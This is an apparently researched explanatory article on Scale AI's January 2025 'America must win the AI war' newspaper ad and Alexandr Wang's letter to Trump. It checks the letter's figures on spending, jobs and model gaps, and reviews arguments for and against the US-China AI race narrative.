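# Scale AI's January 2025 newspaper ad "America must win the AI war"

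## Scale AI and American talk of an AI race with China, 2017 to January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the San Francisco company Scale AI ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post. It carried one sentence, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war," and a QR code linking to a letter on Scale AI's website. In the letter, the chief executive, Alexandr Wang, made five policy requests to Trump.

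Scale AI and its argument were already familiar in Washington when the ad ran. The company had worked for the Pentagon since 2020. Since 2017, people had claimed that the United States and China were in a contest for AI supremacy that one of them would win, and they had used this race narrative to support very different demands.

### What Scale AI sold

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the United States developed the atomic bomb. His parents, immigrants from China, worked as physicists at the national laboratory there. He dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded Scale AI with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was 19. He had just turned 28 when the ad ran. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* that Wang was a guest at the inauguration, along with the heads of Alphabet and Meta.

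The company's original business was data labelling, in which paid workers sort, mark or write examples that AI models learn from. For self-driving cars, workers outline the pedestrians and vehicles in many camera images, and a model trained on those images learns to find them in unmarked images. For language models such as ChatGPT, workers write good answers to sample questions or pick the better of two answers from a model, and the developer trains the model towards the answers people preferred.

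Scale AI hired this labour through a worldwide network of contractors, which Albergotti put at hundreds of thousands of people. Two former workers sued the company in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging that it underpaid them and wrongly classed them as contractors. Wang listed the company's customers in testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), the record of a July 2023 hearing. They began with the self-driving programmes at General Motors and Toyota and later included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

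Two newer lines of business, testing and software, mattered more to the military. Scale AI measured how accurate and reliable other companies' models were, and in February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired it for a year to work out how the military should test language models. Its Donovan software uses language models to help officers make sense of large volumes of reports. In May 2023 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps agreed to run Donovan on a classified network. Scale AI also worked with Meta on Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's language model.

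Scale AI raised $1 billion in May 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*). The round valued the company at $13.8 billion, and the backers included Nvidia, Amazon and Meta (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *AI training data provider Scale AI closes $1B round at $13.8B valuation*). Scale AI's revenue for 2024 was $870 million.

The Pentagon's share of that revenue is easy to overstate. Scale AI's first large defence contract dates from September 2020, when the Army agreed to pay up to $90.8 million for research on well-labelled datasets. The Army had received one bid (Edwards, 2020, *Scale AI Gets Potential $91M Army Contract*). By the contract's end in September 2024, the Army had committed $105.6 million, according to the entry *W911QX20C0051* in HigherGov's federal procurement database.

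Accounts of Scale AI often cite a larger figure, $249 million. In January 2022 the company announced its selection under a "$249 million-ceiling" blanket purchase agreement with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI office. Under such an agreement, the government settles terms with suppliers in advance and pays only when an agency places an order. The ceiling covered the combined orders of all 79 suppliers, and JAIC capped each award at $15 million. DataRobot (2022), another supplier, advertised the same $249 million in its press release. As of April 2025, HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073* showed that the government had committed nothing to Scale AI under the agreement. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026, still describes it as a $249 million deal that Scale AI "received".

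Defence was probably a modest part of the business when the ad ran. The Army contract averaged about $26 million a year, roughly 3% of 2024 revenue, although that figure excludes Donovan and the testing work. The larger contracts came later. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported a fivefold increase on a $100 million deal from September 2025.

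### The race narrative from 2017 to 2022

American fear of losing to China in AI took hold in 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The publication Transformer traces how American companies and officials used the plan. Transformer has a stake in the story because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the think tanks involved. Within the year, the defence consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

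According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

In 2018, senators were considering new rules for companies like Facebook after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules.

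Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he urged technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal commission chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not ready to compete in AI. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter limits on selling chip-making equipment abroad.

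The Biden administration acted on that last request in October 2022 with broad export controls on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The controls were meant to limit China's compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Chips are the bottom layer of what the industry calls the technology stack. Cloud services, models and software all depend on them, so a chip shortage slows work on every other layer. WIRED credited several officials with preparing the controls, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. Transformer attributes the policy partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain a permanent lead.

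### Wang's testimony of July 2023

Wang gave Congress his own version of this argument on 18 July 2023, eighteen months before the ad, at a hearing of the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and information technology. He said that AI would dominate the next era of warfare, and that wars are won by the country that puts new technology into its fighting forces fastest and most effectively. He warned that if the United States failed to win on AI, it risked ceding influence, technological leadership and democracy to adversaries like China. He said he had seen rapid progress in facial recognition and its use for surveillance on an investor trip to China four years earlier. He also told the chairman that data was "the ammunition in an AI war".

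Wang's main evidence was that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI that year as the US government, as he said in his opening statement. Richard McCormick, a Republican from Georgia, objected that this left out private investment, where America had a huge advantage. Wang agreed that the private total was "an incredible sum". He then said the large disparity was in military AI, where China was investing "3X more".

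That is a different comparison, and Wang's own figures do not support the multiple. They come from his essay *The AI War and How to Win It*, which the committee printed in the hearing record. For 2020, the essay puts Chinese military spending on AI at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion and the Pentagon's at $800 million to $1.3 billion, so China spent about twice as much. As a share of its total military budget ($178 billion for China, $693 billion for the United States), China spent about eight times as much, which the essay rounds up to ten. The figures were also getting old, since Transformer put the Pentagon's AI request for 2024 at $1.8 billion, well above the top of the 2020 range. TIME mentioned none of this and reported that China was spending three times more than the United States "on developing AI tools".

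Wang asked Congress for a five-part programme he called AI Overmatch:

- more government investment in AI;
- a central repository for military data, since the Pentagon produced over 22 terabytes a day and wasted most of it;
- testing and evaluation of AI systems, to check that they are accurate and follow the Pentagon's ethical principles;
- new "pathfinder" projects on the model of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme of 2017;
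- AI training for the defence workforce.

Scale AI sold data preparation and testing, and Wang mentioned its work in both areas when he made the requests. Critics of the race narrative later emphasised this kind of overlap. The essay seems, from the events it mentions, to date from around the turn of 2023. It makes most of the same recommendations, but none on testing. In it, Wang also wanted a quarter of the defence budget to shift to AI-enabled capabilities by 2032, which would be about $173 billion on the 2020 budget. He named no such target in his opening statement to the subcommittee.

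Witnesses at the hearing, including Wang, also gave considerable evidence that America was ahead. Wang said the country had the best scientists, the leading AI chip company in Nvidia and a military fleet whose data could give it an "insurmountable" advantage. He expected Beijing to "squash" much of its own language-model work because it could not censor the results, which is hard to reconcile with his description of AI as China's Apollo project. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, testified that a year earlier he would have given China the advantage in data and would have called hardware a toss-up. He thought language models and the chip controls might now be shifting the competition in America's favor.

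### AGI and the essays of 2024

In 2023, Wang's argument about the AI race with China focused on weapons, data and procurement. The most widely circulated versions of the argument in 2024 were about AGI, which had become a serious worry inside the Biden administration after the release of ChatGPT.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest statement of the race argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. He writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could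 be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner did not think China was close at the time. American companies had committed far more to AI, and he rated the best Chinese models as equal to those of second-tier US labs. He worried that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", China could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He acknowledged that the race he described was partly a forecast. The Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he would not count on it.

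He also makes a safety argument that Wang's testimony lacks. In a close arms race, he argues, neither side could risk stopping to check that its systems were under control. The United States could slow down at the dangerous moments if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. He dismisses an early treaty as unstable because a country that cheated could gain a permanent advantage within months. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. He asks the government and the labs to secure the labs against spying, build the big computing clusters on American soil and develop AI for defence.

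Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed something similar in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". According to Transformer's summary, a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly while denying rivals key chips. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face superior military force. Amodei wanted Washington to tighten export controls.

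That same year the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used China to argue against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. The firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner and Amodei feared China partly because a close race would leave less time for safety work, whereas the campaign against SB 1047 presented a safety requirement as a reason the United States would lose the race.

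By January 2025, the idea of an AI race with China had support in both parties. Axios, as quoted by Transformer, reported that month that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Wang spent the inauguration weekend talking to people who were about to replace those officials, including some future cabinet secretaries, and told Albergotti that they were "listening".

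## What the ad and the letter said, and whether the figures hold

The printed page had the sentence in bold white letters with the QR code below it, according to Transformer, and nothing about budgets, jobs or energy. All five requests were in the letter. Some news coverage confused the ad with the letter. *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang has published an open letter lobbying Trump* describes a full-page ad "asking the Trump administration to invest more in AI", but Wang made that request only in the letter.

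### The week of the ad

Trump took office on Monday 20 January. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and competed with OpenAI's o1, then among the best of its kind. The ad ran the next day. Wang does not name DeepSeek in the letter, but he mentions "very powerful advances" in China over the past month, which probably refers to a model DeepSeek had released on Christmas Day. The wider alarm came after the ad. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week, the largest such loss in US history, according to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, a May 2025 analysis by the security company Recorded Future.

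On Thursday Wang gave an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S.* (2025), which carries CNBC's account, quotes him calling DeepSeek's Christmas model "earth-shattering" and saying DeepSeek was the top performer "or roughly on par with the best American models". Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, was more confident of the American lead at the same event. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) quotes her as saying the United States was "probably a year-plus ahead in models".

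Wang also said that Chinese labs had more advanced chips than people thought. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quotes him as saying it was his "understanding" that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He said DeepSeek could not discuss them because US export controls barred their sale to China. Elon Musk endorsed the claim, but others rejected it outright. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*.

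*DeepSeek allegedly used banned chips, says Scale AI CEO* (Cyber Daily, 2025) reports DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, with 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.58 million. This does not disprove Wang's claim, because the cost of one training run is weak evidence of how many chips a company owns. A company with 50,000 chips could complete 2.788 million chip-hours in about 56 hours. Wang's number remains unproven and is hard for outsiders to check. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve research note, Haag (2025) calls the data on China's high-end computing unreliable and warns that widespread chip smuggling may lead people to underestimate how much China has.

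### The five steps

In the letter on Scale AI's website, Wang lists five steps for Trump to begin in his first 100 days:

1. The government should divide its AI money among compute, data and algorithms roughly as technology companies do, then spend more than China on putting AI to use. Wang names no agency, sum or deadline.
2. The administration should set up a task force from several agencies to review "immediately" all regulations that affect the AI workforce. The letter does not say which regulations. In April, Wang (2025) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that he wanted policies "flexible enough" for the work of training, fine-tuning and evaluating AI systems.
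3. Trump should use executive action to require every federal agency to be "fully AI-ready" by 2027. This mostly means putting government data into a form that AI systems can use.
4. The new National Energy Council should launch a plan within 100 days to produce the cheapest energy and electricity in the world.
5. The government should regulate AI by sector and use, and test the most advanced models for unforeseen risks. The White House should tell agency heads to find out where existing rules apply and where new ones may be necessary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, should develop methods for testing AI systems. None of this has a deadline.

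The energy step has some of the best evidence, though Wang cites no figures for it. According to Haag, China has roughly 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States has 1,293. In 2024, China added 429 gigawatts, more than 15 times as much as the United States.

Wang calls the contest with China a "technological arms race" and an "AI war", but none of his five steps concerns weapons or troops, and the Defense Department comes up only as a Scale AI customer. The steps are industrial policy, and milder than Wang's 2023 testimony, which asked for new military AI projects. They also leave out export controls, although two days later, at Davos, he said the controls would limit how many more chips Chinese labs could get. In a later submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Scale AI recommended stronger enforcement of existing controls and a review of them before any new ones.

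The fifth step is headed "Ensure safety without stifling innovation", and in the letter Wang treats the two goals as compatible. He was blunter in his interview with Albergotti, published the morning the ad ran. He wanted standards that would prevent major harms, but added: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

In the fifth step, Wang still asked for tests of the most advanced models, and he accepted that the review might lead to new rules. But he did not say in the letter what should happen if a model does badly in testing, or whether its developer would have to hold it back. The ranking he gave Albergotti suggests that he would be reluctant to require a delay if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

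### How the letter would divide the money

Wang bases the first step on a claim that the government spends its AI money on the wrong things. He writes that leading technology companies put about 60% of their investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government puts roughly 90% into algorithms. He told Albergotti that "algorithms" included academic and theoretical research, and that the government's other 10% went to compute and data combined.

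If the government had $1 billion to spend, it would now put $900 million into algorithms and $100 million into compute and data together, by Wang's numbers. Under the companies' split, it would put $600 million into compute, $300 million into data and $100 million into algorithms. Funding for research on algorithms would fall by $800 million, or almost 90%, while spending on compute and data would rise ninefold.

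Wang does not describe this as a cut, and he also wants a much larger total. If China really spends ten times as much and Washington matched it, the $1 billion would become $10 billion, and algorithms would get $1 billion, slightly more than now. But funding for algorithms would fall unless the total rose at least ninefold, and Wang puts the new split before the increase. If the government adopted only the new split, it would lose most of its research on algorithms.

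A government has good reasons to spend its research budget differently than a company does. Companies buy compute largely to build and run products they can sell. They have less reason to pay for basic research, since competitors can use the published results too, and this is a large part of why governments fund it. Private money for compute is also plentiful. Recorded Future cites a projection of more than $320 billion in US capital spending on AI for 2025, so an extra $600 million of public compute would add less than 0.2%. Moving $800 million out of research would matter much more, because that is over a quarter of the $2.8 billion the 2025 federal budget set aside for civilian AI research.

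Wang's argument is stronger for agencies that use AI. A tax office running AI on its own records has to pay for computing and for organizing those records, but it needs little new theory. University researchers may also need public compute, since few can afford what companies buy. Scale AI later told the White House science office that federal funding had not kept pace with changes in research, "particularly in data and compute". That is a reason to give researchers more of both, but it does not show that 60/30/10 is the right split for them.

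Wang cites no source for either split, and none has turned up. He often uses these three categories. He described the same "three pillars" in an interview with Andreessen Horowitz, without giving percentages.

The 30% for data also looks high. If the projected $320 billion were the 60% that companies spend on compute, they would be spending $160 billion on data. Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was $870 million. The comparison is rough, because companies also collect data themselves and much of their computing serves users instead of training new models. Even so, $160 billion is hard to account for. The government's 90% is also hard to check. The federal research budget has its own category for high-capacity computing, which Recorded Future says is growing quickly, and Wang does not explain in the letter how he counted it.

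### Does China spend ten times as much?

Wang writes that China's government outspends the US government "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". He cites no source for this either, and there is no official Chinese total to check the claim against. Allen (2023) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China does not disclose what its national and local governments spend on AI.

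In his 2023 testimony, Wang had put the figure at three times. The higher number may come from his essay, which compared shares of military budgets rather than dollars and rounded the result up to ten. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, gave almost the same figure at the hearing, according to the House Armed Services Committee's record. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated Chinese military spending on AI from more than 66,000 military purchasing records from 2020, among which it found 343 AI contracts. It judged the spending "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military".

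Estimates that include non-military spending vary widely. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), also from CSET, put China's public spending on AI research at a few billion dollars in 2018 and rejected claims that it was tens of billions. MIT Technology Review wrote at the time that the numbers contradicted the prevailing narrative. Recorded Future gives a similar figure for China's central government, with low confidence, and thinks US federal spending on civilian AI is probably somewhat higher.

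China probably leads once local funding is included. Its "guidance funds", which combine public and private capital to invest in companies, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Recorded Future converts this to an average of $16.7 billion a year from 2013, but warns that the underlying study defined AI companies very broadly. Haag uses the same study, so her figure is not independent confirmation. The highest estimate is a Bank of America forecast, reported by Tech Wire Asia (2025), that the Chinese government would invest $56 billion in AI in 2025.

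The ratio also depends on which American budget figure one uses. The 2025 federal budget had $2.8 billion for civilian AI research, and $11.2 billion for all research on AI and information technology, including military research.

| Chinese government-led investment | Compared with $2.8 billion | Compared with $11.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds, $16.7 billion a year | 6 times | 1.5 times |
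| Bank of America forecast, $56 billion | 20 times | 5 times |

Numbers like these can give a ratio near ten, but the Chinese figures are for investment in companies and infrastructure, and the American ones are for research. Neither set isolates money for adoption, which is what Wang describes. China's governments together probably do spend more on AI, but "about 10 times" is not a measured figure.

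It is also unclear whether the money has given China a lead in using AI. Two months before the letter, Ding argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024) that China was weak at spreading new technology through its economy, partly because it had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey in which 56% of organizations in Greater China used AI, against 57% in North America. Other surveys that Haag compares put China well ahead, though they define adoption differently. China does have far more factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States. Some of its spending was also wasted. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle.

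### Jobs, output and the gap between models

Wang supports the workforce step with "estimates" that AI will create up to 50 million jobs and provide up to $15.7 trillion of global economic output by 2030. The $15.7 trillion figure matches a 2017 forecast by the accounting firm PwC. Wang gives no source for the jobs figure and does not say whether it accounts for jobs lost to AI. He told Albergotti that AI would create more jobs in the end, as long as the United States helped workers move into new roles. The letter does not include that condition, and the task force he proposes would review regulations rather than retrain workers.

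His last checkable claim is that Chinese models were "more than a year behind" in 2023 and no longer were by January 2025. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability to work out how far Chinese models trail American ones. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, so Wang's "more than a year" fits only the top of the range. His claim that the lag had shrunk by January 2025 is better supported. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) says that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, the month after the letter. In May, Recorded Future put the lag at three to six months.

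Measurements from 2026 disagree about how much of the gap is left. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the distance between the top models has "closed almost completely". According to Business Today, the report found that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026. An evaluation by NIST's AI testing center in May 2026 put DeepSeek about eight months behind. In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter noted that a skeptic could object to tests that only the US government can run.

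Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is only indirect evidence about China, but Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to release open-weight models.

A lead of 2.7% and a lag of several months can both be right. The percentage compares scores on a single date, while the lag is the time the weaker side takes to reach a score the stronger side already has. A few months can still matter. Epoch AI says the four-month gap in its index is about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

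## Reactions, and the argument over the word "war"

On 23 February 2025, a month after the ad ran, Wang had to defend its one sentence at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha, in a session on the "global AI race". The interviewer, Felix Salmon of Axios, asked people to raise their hands if they agreed that America must win the AI war. According to Axios' *Global AI fight*, fewer than half a dozen did, and almost everyone else who voted disagreed. TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025) counted two. TRT World belongs to Turkey's state broadcaster, and its article is openly hostile to Wang, but its count is close to Axios'.

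The vote is poor evidence of opinion in the Gulf or anywhere else. The voters had chosen to attend a technology conference and could see how their neighbours voted, and neither outlet reported how many abstained. The question also combined two claims, that there is an AI war and that America ought to win it, so someone who wanted China to win and someone who only disliked the word "war" would both have voted no. The vote does show that a sentence written for Trump was unpopular in a room full of Scale AI's potential foreign customers.

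Salmon then asked what America was fighting for. Wang answered that nearly every country would probably end up building its AI on either the American or the Chinese technology stack, and that the critical question was which ideologies were "baked into the technology". He conceded that AI should also reflect cultural differences between countries. Salmon brought up Edward Snowden, whose 2013 leaks revealed global surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He asked whether a country in the Middle East, Europe or Africa had a good option if Washington could probably see data on American technology and Beijing could perhaps see data on Chinese technology. Wang replied, in TRT World's paraphrase, that American technology was better and closer to "free speech" values, which did not address who could read a country's data.

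Wang had signed a contract with Qatar's government the same day. The country's communications ministry announced a five-year agreement under which Scale AI would supply AI tools for public services and help train the national workforce. Middle East AI News' *Qatar signs 5-year deal with Scale AI to enhance government services* reports that the agreement could lead to more than 50 applications, and lists Scale AI as a key sponsor of the conference. Reuters' *Qatar signs deal with Scale AI to use AI to boost government services* (2025) quotes Trevor Thompson, the company's global head of growth, calling the deal "a blueprint for other governments around the world".

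If winning Wang's AI war means that other countries build on American technology, then the Qatar deal, an ordinary sale, was also a small victory. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, similarly defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

### The charge of self-interest

Critics' obvious first complaint is that Wang asked the government to buy what he sold. Transformer describes the ad as part of a long campaign by technology companies to win contracts and lighter regulation by citing China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication. OpenAI's submission for Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal.

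Much of Wang's letter fits the charge. The 30% for data, the "AI-ready" agencies and the new testing methods all matched work the Pentagon had already paid Scale AI to do. Even the review of workforce regulations might have helped the company, whose former workers were suing it over their status as contractors.

Some of Wang's requests would have helped Scale AI's customers and investors more directly than the company itself. He wanted cheap energy and twice as much money for compute as for data, but Scale AI sold neither electricity nor computing.

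Albergotti, who broke the story of the ad, called it "a huge mistake" to treat such ideas as self-interested hype, arguing that dismissing the importance of AI could have dire consequences for the United States. This only partly answers the charge, because a person can think AI is enormously important and still doubt that 30% of the federal AI budget should go to data.

A better reply is that Wang's financial motive doesn't make his claims false. A company that prepares data for the Pentagon will profit if agencies organize their records, but it is also in a good position to know how badly organized those records are. Wang's interest matters most for claims that readers have only his word for, such as the 60/30/10 split and the claim that China spends ten times as much. It matters much less for China's lead in generating capacity, which anyone can look up.

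Other people in this debate also have a financial stake in it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays, and Transformer reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it could still be right.

### Is China racing?

A more serious criticism is that the race narrative gets China wrong. Its best-known proponent is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence and author of *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his argument at length. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strong version of the narrative, in which the winner gains lasting global dominance, comes almost entirely from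 the West. He does think American companies are racing each other to AGI, a view reflected in the title of his later article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including Transformer's editor, followed this with "When the Chips Are Down", a paper on how technology companies have used the race narrative. Transformer's May 2026 article draws mostly on that paper. The three works therefore make a single case and should not count as independent findings.

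Their main evidence is what the Chinese government has planned and done. Its AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, contains no mention of AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industries, with the economy and an ageing population as the pressing concerns. The government has not gathered the country's compute into one place, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese lab Zhipu had also raised far less than OpenAI, around $2 billion in total compared with $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

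Some of this restraint may be forced. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. A supporter of export controls could conclude from this that the controls are working, and the labs might behave differently if they had more chips.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the phrase as cautious and noncommittal, which seems fair, but its inclusion in the country's main planning document weakens the case that Beijing has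 no interest in AGI.

This counts less against Wang than against Aschenbrenner, who predicted a race to superintelligence. Wang's letter compared spending on "implementation and adoption", and the AI+ Initiative is a plan for both. China can compete hard to put AI into factories and hospitals without trying to reach AGI first. However, the plan does not support Wang's talk of war.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous because projects tied to the Communist Party would run safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he argued, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He concluded that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. His case for staying ahead does not depend on what China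 is attempting now. Anthropic, his company, also argued in a 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead, because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has an interest here too.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's argument incomplete. A country can lead in model benchmarks, cyber defence, robotics or factory adoption, and different countries may lead in each. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to produce drones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if Chinese systems could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could neither detect nor repair.

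Bauschard offers this as a reason for calm, but it can also be a reason for worry, because China already has far more factory robots and electricity than the United States and might need only a modest lead in models to turn them into military strength. Amodei has not shown that a Chinese lead would bring domination, nor have his critics shown that it would be harmless. Evidence that Beijing is not racing today does not settle how dangerous such a lead would be.

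### Does talk of war bring on the race?

The third criticism is that if American leaders keep announcing a race or a war, China may decide it has to join in, and both countries may drop safety rules that slow them down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning they oppose as four assumptions:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control over everyone else.
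3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing or probably will.

The evidence for these four claims is uneven. Predicted timelines for AGI have become much shorter in recent years, which supports the first. Nobody can test the second yet, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it because a country slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The third is hard to deny if the second is true. The fourth is the disputed claim about China.

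With all four in place, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the scores. They cut a mutual race to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3, because it may not bring domination. A country whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing. But if the rival races, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so on these numbers alone racing is never the worse choice. The scores are only meant to rank outcomes. The argument depends mainly on another premise, that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, while agreements or credible threats can make the rival less likely to.

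Some evidence supports the first half of that premise. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek after January 2025. They describe a loop in which US controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, a Chinese lab did well with it, and American officials took the result as grounds for more controls. Chinese state media took the same chip as proof that the blockade had failed and that Chinese firms should rely on themselves. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American controls and Chinese retaliation, and warns that it could reach Taiwan.

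This is decent evidence that policies provoke other policies, but weaker evidence that words do. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, and nothing here links a decision in Beijing to Wang's ad.

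### Does it weaken safety rules?

People use the AI race as an argument against regulation. David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it works only if dropping safety rules produces a lasting lead, the rules seriously slow innovation, and the extra speed leaves the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three premises.

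On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence that no single lead lasts, but American labs have kept gaining new ones, and Chinese models have trailed by several months on average since 2023.

On the second, he reports that companies find clear rules helpful, but he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but AI may be different. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. This is a blogger's rough calculation, but opponents of safety rules who cite China would need to show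 that the true effect is many times larger.

Abiri's third point, that deregulation makes a country less safe, is mostly a forecast. Much of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) is also a forecast. The paper, which shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, describes three dangers for the United States in a race to superintelligence: China could win, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of the AI.

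The first danger needs little proof, since a race can have at most one winner. Rendall and colleagues support the second with past cases in which states attacked rivals they feared would soon overtake them. They also give reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the other country's data centres would be extraordinarily risky because both countries have nuclear weapons.

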